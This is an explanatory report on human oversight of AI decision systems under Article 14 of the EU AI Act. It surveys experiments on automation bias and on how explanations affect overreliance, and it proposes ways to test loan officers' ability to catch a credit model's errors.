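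Attitudes may matter more in other tasks. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors if they viewed AI more favourably or if a correction took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A bank that requires a written justification for overriding a model's decision, but not for accepting it, may therefore be encouraging automation bias.

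### Experts who rely on AI too little

Other experiments have found the opposite problem, automation neglect, in which people give too little weight to an AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them, measured against the combined judgement of five senior specialists, but its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. On this measure, the radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough.

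The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This is the double counting that Jonas risks with missed payments, and it explains how an accurate AI can do harm. If the radiologists had only underweighted the AI's prediction, they would just have wasted some of its information. Because they also double counted, they did better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

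*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with people at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice.

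Automation bias can still exist despite these results, because people can give AI too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong. The two faults need different remedies. If the bank's officers already discount the model, a warning about automation bias could make their decisions worse. To find out which way its officers err, the bank again needs a test that includes both right and wrong outputs.

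### What a duty of awareness can require

Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. On this narrow reading, the provider only has to make awareness possible and isn't responsible for whether the loan officer heeds the warning.

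Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. They argue that this requirement means nothing if nobody checks whether a warning made overseers aware of the bias. Where awareness is not enough, they would also require proportionate measures that research has shown to reduce the bias itself. The legal text does not state this interpretation, and no court has confirmed it.

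A provider could not prevent automation bias alone, because the bank controls the workload, the training and what happens to an officer who makes a mistake. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that the bank, too, must make its officers aware of it, since it has to give them the necessary competence and support.

Enforcement would be difficult even on the stricter reading. One wrongly accepted refusal does not prove bias, and re-creating the officer's working conditions in a later experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the records, including how long each decision took. For example, records showing that an officer accepted ninety refusals after eight seconds each could suggest bias.

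Sometimes there is no agreed right answer against which to measure automation bias. Suppose a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80 per cent, but an employer might look at the candidates and consider the result fair. Nobody could say with confidence that an overseer who accepted the result had shown automation bias.

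Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research. They consider experimental testing a possible gold standard but doubt that standards bodies will want to prescribe it for every high-risk system. The draft standard on human oversight now has a clause on testing for automation bias.

The bank must also comply with the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself such a decision if it is decisive for whether the applicant gets the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank whose officers are fully aware of automation bias could comply with the AI Act and still be making automated decisions.

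### Whether awareness reduces the bias

The clinicians in the knee experiment had about as much awareness as a provider could hope to create. The researchers first showed them examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely, especially when its confidence was low. The screen displayed that confidence in colour with each diagnosis. The AI still misled them, most often when its confidence was lowest. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that it had misled them, and one called its mistakes obvious.

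Recchia and colleagues found something similar with a language model. Participants knew the model was usually but not always correct. After checking its answers online, they became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

Neither experiment had a comparison group without the warning, so the warnings may have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not solve the problem. The reviews covered by *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* provide little other evidence. They mostly recommend training and similar remedies without assessing whether these work. Specific warnings may work better than general ones, because the warning about odd apartments seems to have helped in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment.

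A provider could also change what the overseer sees. The researchers in the knee experiment estimated what would have happened if the AI had withheld its diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was more likely to mislead than to help. Misled readings would have fallen from 132 to 77, and corrected readings only from 833 to 806. These figures come from recombining the clinicians' existing answers, and nobody has tested the method on new scans. A provider who relied on this method alone might also reduce automation bias considerably without giving clinicians the awareness of it that Article 14 requires.

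## When explanations make people trust a system too much

People follow wrong recommendations even when a system gives no reasons for them. To find out whether reasons make this better or worse, experimenters have to vary whether or how the system explains its recommendations to people making decisions, and count separately how often those people follow the right recommendations and the wrong ones.

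### Following and overriding

| | Officer follows the output | Officer overrides the output |
|--|--|--|
| System is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| System is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means overriding it when it is right. Both are behaviours, whereas overtrust is an attitude.

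Changes in different cells can cancel out. Suppose the officer decides 100 test files without explanations and then 100 similar files with them, and the model gets 80 right each time:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|--|--|--|
| Follows the 80 right outputs | 68 (85%) | 72 (90%) |
| Overrides the 20 wrong outputs | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

Her accuracy is 80 per cent both times, but the share of wrong outputs she accepts (her overreliance) rises from 40 to 60 per cent. In signal detection terms, she becomes more reluctant to object (*c* rises from 0.39 to 0.77) and slightly worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones (*d*′ falls from 1.29 to 1.03).

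At work, where the model is right 95 times in 100, the same habits would raise her accuracy from 83.75 to 87.5 per cent. The bank would see an improvement, even though she would catch a third fewer errors. She would score 95 per cent if she accepted everything. Whenever a model is more accurate than its overseer, a rise in the overseer's average accuracy could come from either better judgement or more deference.

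### More agreement with right and wrong answers

This problem affected much of the early evidence in favour of explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at eight experiments on AI systems that explained their outputs. In every one, the AI alone would have done better than people did with its help. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI 75 per cent. An explanation would therefore have improved people's results even if it only made them more likely to accept the AI's answers.

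Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, kept about 100 for each version of each task. Participants either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. In the reviews, the influential words were highlighted, and the logic questions came with a short written argument.

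On the beer reviews, people alone were 82 per cent accurate and the AI was 84 per cent accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw the words supporting its answer highlighted reached 88 per cent. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, compared with showing only the answer and confidence.

For beer reviews and logic questions, an argument for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The average hid these opposite changes. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. For book reviews, however, the highlighting improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were ones that people working alone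 would not have made.

Each participant saw only eight wrong answers about beers or books, or seven wrong answers to logic questions, and everyone doing a task saw the same ones. The results for wrong answers therefore depend heavily on the particular mistakes shown, as the book reviews show.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence against the AI's answer whenever the AI had low confidence. People then agreed with those answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The highlighting may have made them more suspicious without helping them decide correctly. A bank might get the same result if it showed favourable factors beside every doubtful refusal.

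### Narratives in a real selection process

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested explanations in real work. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 innovations, making 3,002 decisions in total. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners working with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovators, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024). Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation without reasons, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale.

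The working paper's abstract (2025) reports that screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it advised rejection. That figure covers both kinds of AI help, so it isn't the effect of the rationales alone, but the rationales increased compliance further.

Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, judged against in-depth expert evaluations. Adding rationales did not improve decisions further, so some of the extra agreement with the AI was probably agreement with bad recommendations. Lane and colleagues also found signs that rationales led screeners to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

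*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis. People relied on an AI more when its prediction was right than when it was wrong, and this difference was clearest when they saw no explanation. Written explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

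### A bar chart that contradicted the CV

People can miss a system's error even when its explanation contains the evidence. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a position in insurance and finance. Participants read each CV and saw a suitability score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40 per cent too low.

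Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, one applicant spoke fluent English and had an above-average final grade, but the chart showed both lowering the score. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could see that something was wrong.

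Participants noticed many of the errors. Their ratings ended up about 27 points from the inaccurate scores, compared with 15 points from the accurate ones. But people who saw bar charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't. For accurate scores, the charts made no significant difference. The effect was small, and the analysis was exploratory because Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that explanations would help people notice errors. Only about 40 per cent of participants had recruiting experience, but the results were much the same after allowing for this.

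The charts made people feel they understood the algorithm better, but did not increase their trust in it or improve their view of its competence. Explanations can therefore increase overreliance without measurably increasing overtrust, so a bank could not rely on a survey of its officers' trust to detect the problem.

### More overrides, but no better ones

Explanations can also make people less likely to follow a system's advice, whether or not the advice is right. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment led by Maria De-Arteaga, who also studied the faulty risk scores in Allegheny County. An AI predicted from short online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override it. Some participants saw job-relevant words highlighted, some saw gender-related words highlighted, and some saw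 no explanation.

Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighting fell on gendered words. These overrides were no more accurate than the others, and people were no more accurate with either kind of highlighting than with no explanation. Participants apparently reacted to seeing gendered words without being able to tell when the AI was wrong.

People who saw job-related words often assumed that the AI was free of gender bias, and so overrode it less. A list of reasonable-looking factors does not justify that assumption. For example, a bank's screen might list income and length of employment, which can both differ systematically between men and women. A loan officer who saw this list might feel reassured that the model ignores sex. The explanation would then make her slower to object to a discriminatory refusal, even though every item in it was true.

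### The pooled picture

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses differences in performance in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring can be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either comparison.

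This result supports the view that explanations do little to improve average performance. It does not measure overreliance, because Vaccaro and colleagues analysed overall performance without separating right from wrong outputs. One would expect this result if explanations had no effect, but also if they made people agree more with both right and wrong outputs.

Unlike the same team's earlier analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found that AI helped people more when it gave explanations than when it did not (*p* = 0.002). AI agents found, selected and summarised the 420 papers in the analysis, which covered generative AI and included 1,955 results. The broad pattern was unchanged, as people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.35).

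The finding comes from comparing separate experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks or better models. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis for future experiments. Written reasons from a language model may also help people with the task by pointing out something they had missed. The AI's help was most valuable in experiments where it outperformed people, and there, more blind agreement would also look like a benefit. The newer result is a good reason to doubt that explanations are useless, but it doesn't show that they help people catch errors.

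### Why an explanation might discourage checking

People might assume that a system is competent because it gives explanations. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) studied this by asking 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the data to make the AI give clearly wrong answers.

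People who found the AI more transparent were, other things being equal, less likely to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with following wrong recommendations more often. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects for correct recommendations. According to them, the same explanation helps people examine the AI's answer but also gives them a reason not to examine it.

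The experiment randomly assigned explanations, but not beliefs about competence or responsibility. Participants reported those beliefs after the 12 decisions, so people who had followed the AI may have rated it highly to make sense of their choices. Hunsicker and colleagues' charts increased overreliance without raising perceived competence, so perceived competence can't fully account for overreliance. Feeling that they understand a score may be enough to make people rely on it too much.

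Fluent text could have a similar effect. Lane and colleagues found that screeners agreed with the AI more when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across the selection criteria. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier evidence that people tend to believe long written explanations if they are plausible, without closely examining their accuracy or logic. This fits the gap between confidence and accuracy in Hong and Roth's experiment. It isn't foolish to give weight to a good argument, since it is often a sign of a good recommendation, but a language model can write an equally good argument for a bad recommendation.

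A third possibility is overload. Lane and colleagues' evaluators had to screen innovations quickly, and the working paper's abstract suggests that under this pressure they relied on the rationales instead of their own judgement. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected something similar when people with a formula on the screen overlooked an unusual number of bathrooms. But overloaded people don't always skip the explanation. In the 2026 experiment on persuasive explanations, people took much longer to decide when the text was extremely persuasive but were not noticeably more accurate, so they may have spent the extra time reading the AI's case without checking it.

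Finally, checking an explanation may take more effort than it seems to be worth. If an officer needs ten minutes to check an explanation and ten minutes to assess the applicant herself, the explanation saves her no time, and she could accept the output immediately. Unlike the other mechanisms, this one implies that making explanations easier to check would reduce overreliance.

### Mazes with visible mistakes

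*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested that implication in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. It explained its suggestion by highlighting a path from the start to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

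The first experiment varied the size of the maze. The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, and no clear difference in medium ones. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall is quick.

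The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information, but people had to trace each step through the maze. Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path, and no different from having no explanation. This is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting.

In another test, the path turned blue after it went through a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong exit, but the group had only 15 people. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them a 50-cent bonus instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice people make based on effort and reward. So the time a bank allows for each file may matter as much as the explanation.

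The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. Participants needed no expertise to know that a path through a wall was certainly wrong, and they had already seen the AI make mistakes while practising with feedback. Errors are harder to spot from a list of credit factors. The officer may learn that missed payments lowered an applicant's score, and confirm that the applicant missed them, but still not know whether the applicant would repay.

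### Hard work and hard judgements

The maze experiments suggest that explanations help most with difficult tasks, but Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They showed 200 people short biographies and an AI's suggestions, and asked them to pick each subject's profession from five options, such as physician and surgeon. About half also saw which words had influenced the AI most.

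Zhang and colleagues chose 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong and that most people in a small pilot study had judged differently from the AI. This ruled out most cases where people and the AI made the same mistake. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people working without AI disagreed with one another.

For easy biographies, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the highlighted words. The advantage shrank as the biographies became harder and disappeared for the hardest (*p* = .039 for the change with difficulty). Even on easy ones, people with explanations gave the same wrong answers as the AI more often than people without AI. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the biographies into three levels of difficulty, the rise in agreement caused by the AI did not differ significantly between the groups at any level, so the evidence is not very strong.

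The two experiments are compatible because they involve different kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes a lot of work to solve, but it has one answer that anyone can recognise. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but the reader has nothing to compare the AI's answer with. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that explanations lead to more appropriate reliance only when they let people verify that the AI is correct. On this view, explanations can save people work but can't replace knowledge they lack. Bansal and colleagues' book reviews fit this view too, because most people could recognise the AI's mistakes.

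Lending involves both kinds of difficulty. Adding up an applicant's debts across six accounts takes work but has a definite answer, and an explanation that shows the sum would make the total easy to check. Judging whether a seasonal worker will catch up on payments in spring is hard, however well the screen presents the file.

### Making people think first

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the AI and those that make them weigh the evidence themselves. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the second approach with "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt quick acceptance, for example by making people decide before they see the AI's answer or wait before it appears. These features significantly reduced overreliance compared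 with simply showing explanations.

In discussing the experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing functions also made people follow correct answers less often. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The forcing functions mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy demanding thought.

Forcing functions therefore suit a bank best when accepting a wrong refusal does much more harm than rejecting a correct one. The bank could require officers to record their own decision before seeing the score, but only for refusals where a mistake would be most serious. Officers would probably prefer the old screen to this procedure.

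### Learning the model's logic in advance

*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports a success with professionals in two experiments. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of apartments. In the second, 200 people working in finance and insurance predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. For each case, participants could make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Before starting, half of them saw how the AI generally used each feature, along with three examples.

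This explanation made people better at judging their own ability. They delegated more often and chose better when to do so. The effect occurred mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own, which reduced their overconfidence. It did not depend on their understanding the AI better, so a test of how well they could predict the AI might have missed the benefit.

The experiment tested delegation rather than oversight, though. Participants did not see the AI's prediction until the end of the experiment, so they could not follow a wrong one or override it. The result is encouraging for a bank deciding which files an officer should handle, but it doesn't show that the officer would catch the model's errors after seeing its recommendation.

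### When each result holds

The experiments that counted responses to wrong outputs differ in how easily people could use the explanation to recognise a mistake:

| Experiment | How people could recognise a mistake | Effect of explanations on following wrong outputs |
|--|--|--|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, large mazes with a highlighted path | See the path go through a wall | Less |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, written directions | Trace every step through the maze | No difference |
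| Zhang and colleagues, easy biographies | Know the answer from the text | Less |
| Zhang and colleagues, hardest biographies | No clear answer to compare | No reduction |
| Bansal and colleagues, book reviews | Most people knew the answer | Less |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews and logic questions | Judge the text or the argument themselves | More |
| Hunsicker and colleagues, job applicants | Compare the bars with the CV | More |

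Easy checking explains most of this pattern, but not Hunsicker and colleagues' result. Comparing five bars with a CV is easy, and the contradictions were plain. One difference is that a maze has a single correct exit, whereas nobody can tell from a CV that an applicant deserves 60 per cent rather than 50. People who thought a score of 20 was too low could raise it to 40 and feel they had corrected it. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that anchoring kept ratings too close to the wrong scores. Explanations seem to work best when people can check them easily, recognise the right answer and act on it by simply rejecting the output.

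The same list of factors could therefore help the bank's officers catch some errors and make them more likely to accept others. If a database fault sets an applicant's income to zero, the list might show "income: €0" beside a payslip for €2,400, and the officer could easily spot the mistake. If the model misjudges a seasonal worker, the list will correctly show two missed payments, and nothing on it will look wrong. An experiment that included only database faults would show that the list reduces overreliance, even if the list also made officers more likely to accept the model's errors of judgement.

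## Comparing the tests with what the law requires

Article 14(4) lists five things that a provider must enable overseers to do, and no single test covers them all. A prediction test comes closest to measuring point (c), interpreting the output. It is somewhat useful for point (a), understanding and monitoring the system, but measures almost nothing about the other three.

### Ability by ability

For point (a), a prediction test shows whether an officer knows how the model normally behaves. Marta would use that knowledge to notice a score corrupted by a database fault. The test doesn't show whether an officer knows which applicants the model tends to misjudge. Planted errors are a better test, as long as they include both data faults and misjudgements and the tester mixes them with correct outputs.

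For point (b), comparing an officer's decisions with and without the model measures automation bias itself, but the law requires only awareness of it. To measure awareness, the tester could then ask the officer how often she thinks the model misled her. If she answers "twice" and the true figure is eleven, she is not aware of the bias, even if she has a training certificate. The clinicians in the knee experiment would probably have done badly on this question, since they denied that the AI had misled them.

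For point (c), a counterfactual prediction test is a reasonable check that the officer can read the list of factors. She could pass it without knowing whether a score of 540 represents a probability or a rank, so the tester should also ask her what the items on the screen mean.

For point (d), an override task gives the officer files on which she should reverse the output or not use the system at all, and follows each decision to the end. One file might concern an applicant who has just moved from abroad and has no credit history, if the provider did not design the model for such people.

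Testing point (e) requires a drill in which the tester simulates a malfunction, times how long the officer takes to halt the system, and checks what state the system is in afterwards. If the stop button halts the scoring but two hundred queued refusal letters still go out, the system has not reached a safe state.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What a prediction test shows | What it misses | Better test |
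|--|--|--|--|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Knowledge of the model's normal behaviour | Where the model is wrong, and when conditions have changed | Planted errors among right outputs |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Nothing | Whether the officer defers after seeing the output, and whether she realises it | Comparison with unaided work, then a question about how often the model misled her |
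| (c) Interpret the output | Whether she can work out what a factor list implies for a changed file | What the score means and how certain it is | Questions about the screen, with counterfactual predictions as one part |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | Nothing | Judgement about when to override, and whether the override takes effect | Override tasks followed to the final decision |
| (e) Intervene or stop | Nothing | Speed, procedure and the state of the system afterwards | Stop drills |

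### Four conditions for effective oversight

The five points are a rather uneven list, in which a stop button stands beside a psychological bias. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start instead from the purpose of reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do it. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
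- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which risks exist and which action would reduce them.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

An overseer is effective only if all four conditions hold. Sterz and colleagues treat each condition as a matter of degree, so "effective" means effective enough for the context, but they don't specify how much is enough.

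A loan officer lacks causal power if her override only adds a note to the file and the refusal still goes out, which Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". She lacks self-control if the work is so dull or tiring that she can't concentrate. Her intentions may not fit the role if her bonus depends on a low default rate, because that gives her a reason to let doubtful refusals stand. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and correct unfairness.

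A prediction test is relevant only to epistemic access, and it covers only part of that. It partly measures whether the officer knows what the model is doing. She also needs to know what harm could follow, which interventions she has and what each would lead to. Some of the knowledge she needs is social or cultural, such as Jonas's knowledge of seasonal work.

Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. Fourteen of them affect epistemic access. Explanations fall under just one of these, the understandability of the system, which affects only epistemic access. Training is the only factor they link to all four conditions. The list is a conceptual scheme, so it doesn't show how large any of these effects are, but it suggests that a better explanation can change little of an overseer's situation.

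The Act also has gaps when compared with the four conditions. Points (a) and (c) of Article 14(4) correspond to epistemic access, and points (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control, but the remaining condition, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent. Article 14(4) doesn't mention the system's input either. An officer can misread a clear output if they don't know that "missed payments" includes those caused by the bank's computer failure.

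Tests are also a poor way to measure intentions. An officer who knows she is being tested has good reason to try hard, even if she normally doesn't. Records of her everyday decisions would be better evidence.

### Checklist or experiment

A checklist can confirm that an overseer has had training and has a stop button, while an experiment can show whether she catches errors. Langer and colleagues point out that even a checklist is harder to write than it looks, because it could go into endless detail, from the skills an overseer must have to the maximum length of a shift.

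An experiment avoids some of these problems, but one experiment usually isn't enough. Reliable conclusions about questions such as which explanation to show may take several studies and a careful synthesis of them. A small firm that can't afford a compliance department will struggle to pay for that.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. This would keep costs down, but a checklist can give a clear but wrong result. It would be safer to decide whether an experiment is necessary based on the possible harm.

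Compliance checklists can be very detailed. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to create a toolkit for recruitment systems, presented in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The toolkit turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. Providers answer the questions with evidence such as test results and system documentation, and should satisfy every item.

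One question on point (c) is which information and interpretability tools, such as feature importance or counterfactuals, enable overseers to interpret outputs properly. The toolkit explains that recruiters should understand a candidate's score well enough to detect errors and perhaps override it. But it suggests the output of interpretability techniques as evidence. A provider could therefore answer with a bar chart like the one that kept people closer to wrong scores in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment.

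The toolkit is still useful for making a provider collect evidence early, while the design can change. It also shows a problem for providers who build on another company's closed language model. They remain responsible for compliance but may not be able to get the information they need about the model. Experiments on overseers have an advantage here because they require only the system's inputs and outputs and people to work with them.

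### What the drafts say about testing

In DIN's table of contents for the draft European standard prEN 18229-3, the clause on testing for automation bias starts on the same page as the next clause, so it can't contain a very detailed procedure. The only heading about reviewers' competence is in the part on remote biometric identification. DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may affect the provider's testing more than the bank's.

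The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until 16 February 2026. ISO/IEC says it covers human control and monitoring for all types of organisation. As guidance, it can recommend a way of testing overseers but can't oblige a provider to reach a pass mark.

Spain's guideline is more specific. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so the organisation can see how people respond. In one of its examples, a system that manages an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice the error, mark it as wrong and enter the correct dose. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before release and for training.

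This is a planted-error test, though AESIA doesn't call it one, and AESIA offers it as a measure for point (b). But AESIA doesn't include a comparison with unaided work, which a test of automation bias needs, or specify a number of errors or a pass mark. Its examples also don't measure how often people reject correct proposals, so a doctor who changed every dose would seem vigilant.

AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a planted error in real use could lead to a real mistake. But people may be more careful when they know they are in a test. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), mentions another option in *Human review*, part of its audit guidance. In "mystery shopping", an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. A bank could combine the two ideas by putting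 invented applicants into an officer's normal queue and blocking any letters to them.

### "Meaningful" involvement under data protection law

Regulators had to judge human reviewers before the AI Act. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may want to show that a person was really involved. According to guidance summarised by the ICO, reviewers must weigh up the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and must have the authority and competence to go against it.

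The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) links this rule to the AI Act, citing Article 14 to show that human involvement is meant to protect people from the negative effects of algorithmic decisions. The regulator's later guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Jonas does this when he considers how seasonal workers are paid. Marta can't do it by predicting the model's output, however accurately, because that output depends only on the model's inputs.

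UK law now expresses the test in much the same words. Under the ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026), a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. In the ICO's hiring example, a manager is meaningfully involved in choosing the successful candidate after weighing up their score, profile and answers, but not in rejecting another candidate with a click because of a low automated score.

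Article 22 therefore depends on what someone did in a particular case, while Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do. An officer could pass every test of ability and still confirm a series of refusals without considering them. The relevant evidence is in the records, so the ICO, in its audit guidance, expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them.

If the model is wrong about 5 per cent of applicants, an officer who handles 500 files should meet about 25 errors. If she has overridden nothing, she has missed them all. If she has overridden 25 decisions, she may have caught every error or reversed 25 correct decisions, and the override log can't show which without an independent check of the files.

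### A right to know what would have changed the result

A February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may at first seem to support prediction tests. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025).

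The explanation must describe the procedure and principles applied, so that the person can understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. A complex formula is not enough. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that it "could be appropriate" to say how far different data would have led to a different result. The Court thus treats this information as one suitable way to explain a decision, not a requirement for every explanation.

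A refused loan applicant might be told that the model would have approved the loan with one missed payment instead of two. A counterfactual prediction test would suit this kind of explanation quite well. The tester could show applicants the explanation and ask whether the model would have approved them with other changes to their data. If they can't tell, they probably haven't understood what decided their case.

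But the ruling gives the right to an explanation to the applicant, not the loan officer, and it doesn't establish that someone who understands how the data affected the result can oversee the system. Even for the applicant, being able to predict the result isn't enough, because the Court also had in mind her ability to challenge a refusal. For that she needs grounds for thinking the refusal wrong, such as proof that one of the missed payments never happened.

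Human oversight can even weaken this protection. Wilson, Swana and colleagues point out in *Humanwashing* (2026) that the GDPR's protections for automated decisions don't apply once a person is involved in the decision. A bank that adds an officer may therefore have fewer duties to applicants under the GDPR, which is hard to justify if the officer catches no errors. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. As Punzi and colleagues note, it gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation from the deployer.

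### A test battery for the loan officer

Suppose the bank wants to test one officer on all five abilities. The numbers below are illustrative, and no law or standard prescribes them.

| Part | Material | Illustrative pass mark |
|--|--|--|
| Planted errors, point (a) | 200 files with the model's output: 25 data faults, 25 misjudgements and 150 right outputs | Overrules at least 35 of the 50 wrong outputs and at most 5 of the 150 right ones |
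| Comparison with unaided work, point (b) | The same 200 files without the output, at least four weeks apart | Follows the model into error on at most 15% of the wrong outputs that she judged correctly alone |
| Interpretation, point (c) | 20 questions about the screen and 40 counterfactual predictions | 18 of 20 questions; fewer than 28 of 40 predictions means more training |
| Override, point (d) | 10 files taken through the bank's full procedure | All 10 final decisions match hers |
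| Stop drill, point (e) | Two simulated faults a year, without warning | Halts the system within 10 minutes, and no letters go out afterwards |

The pass marks for planted errors are based on what an officer must do to reduce the total number of errors. If the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and she overrules 70 per cent of its wrong outputs, she must overrule no more than 3.7 per cent of its right ones. Five out of 150 is 3.3 per cent, which is within that limit.

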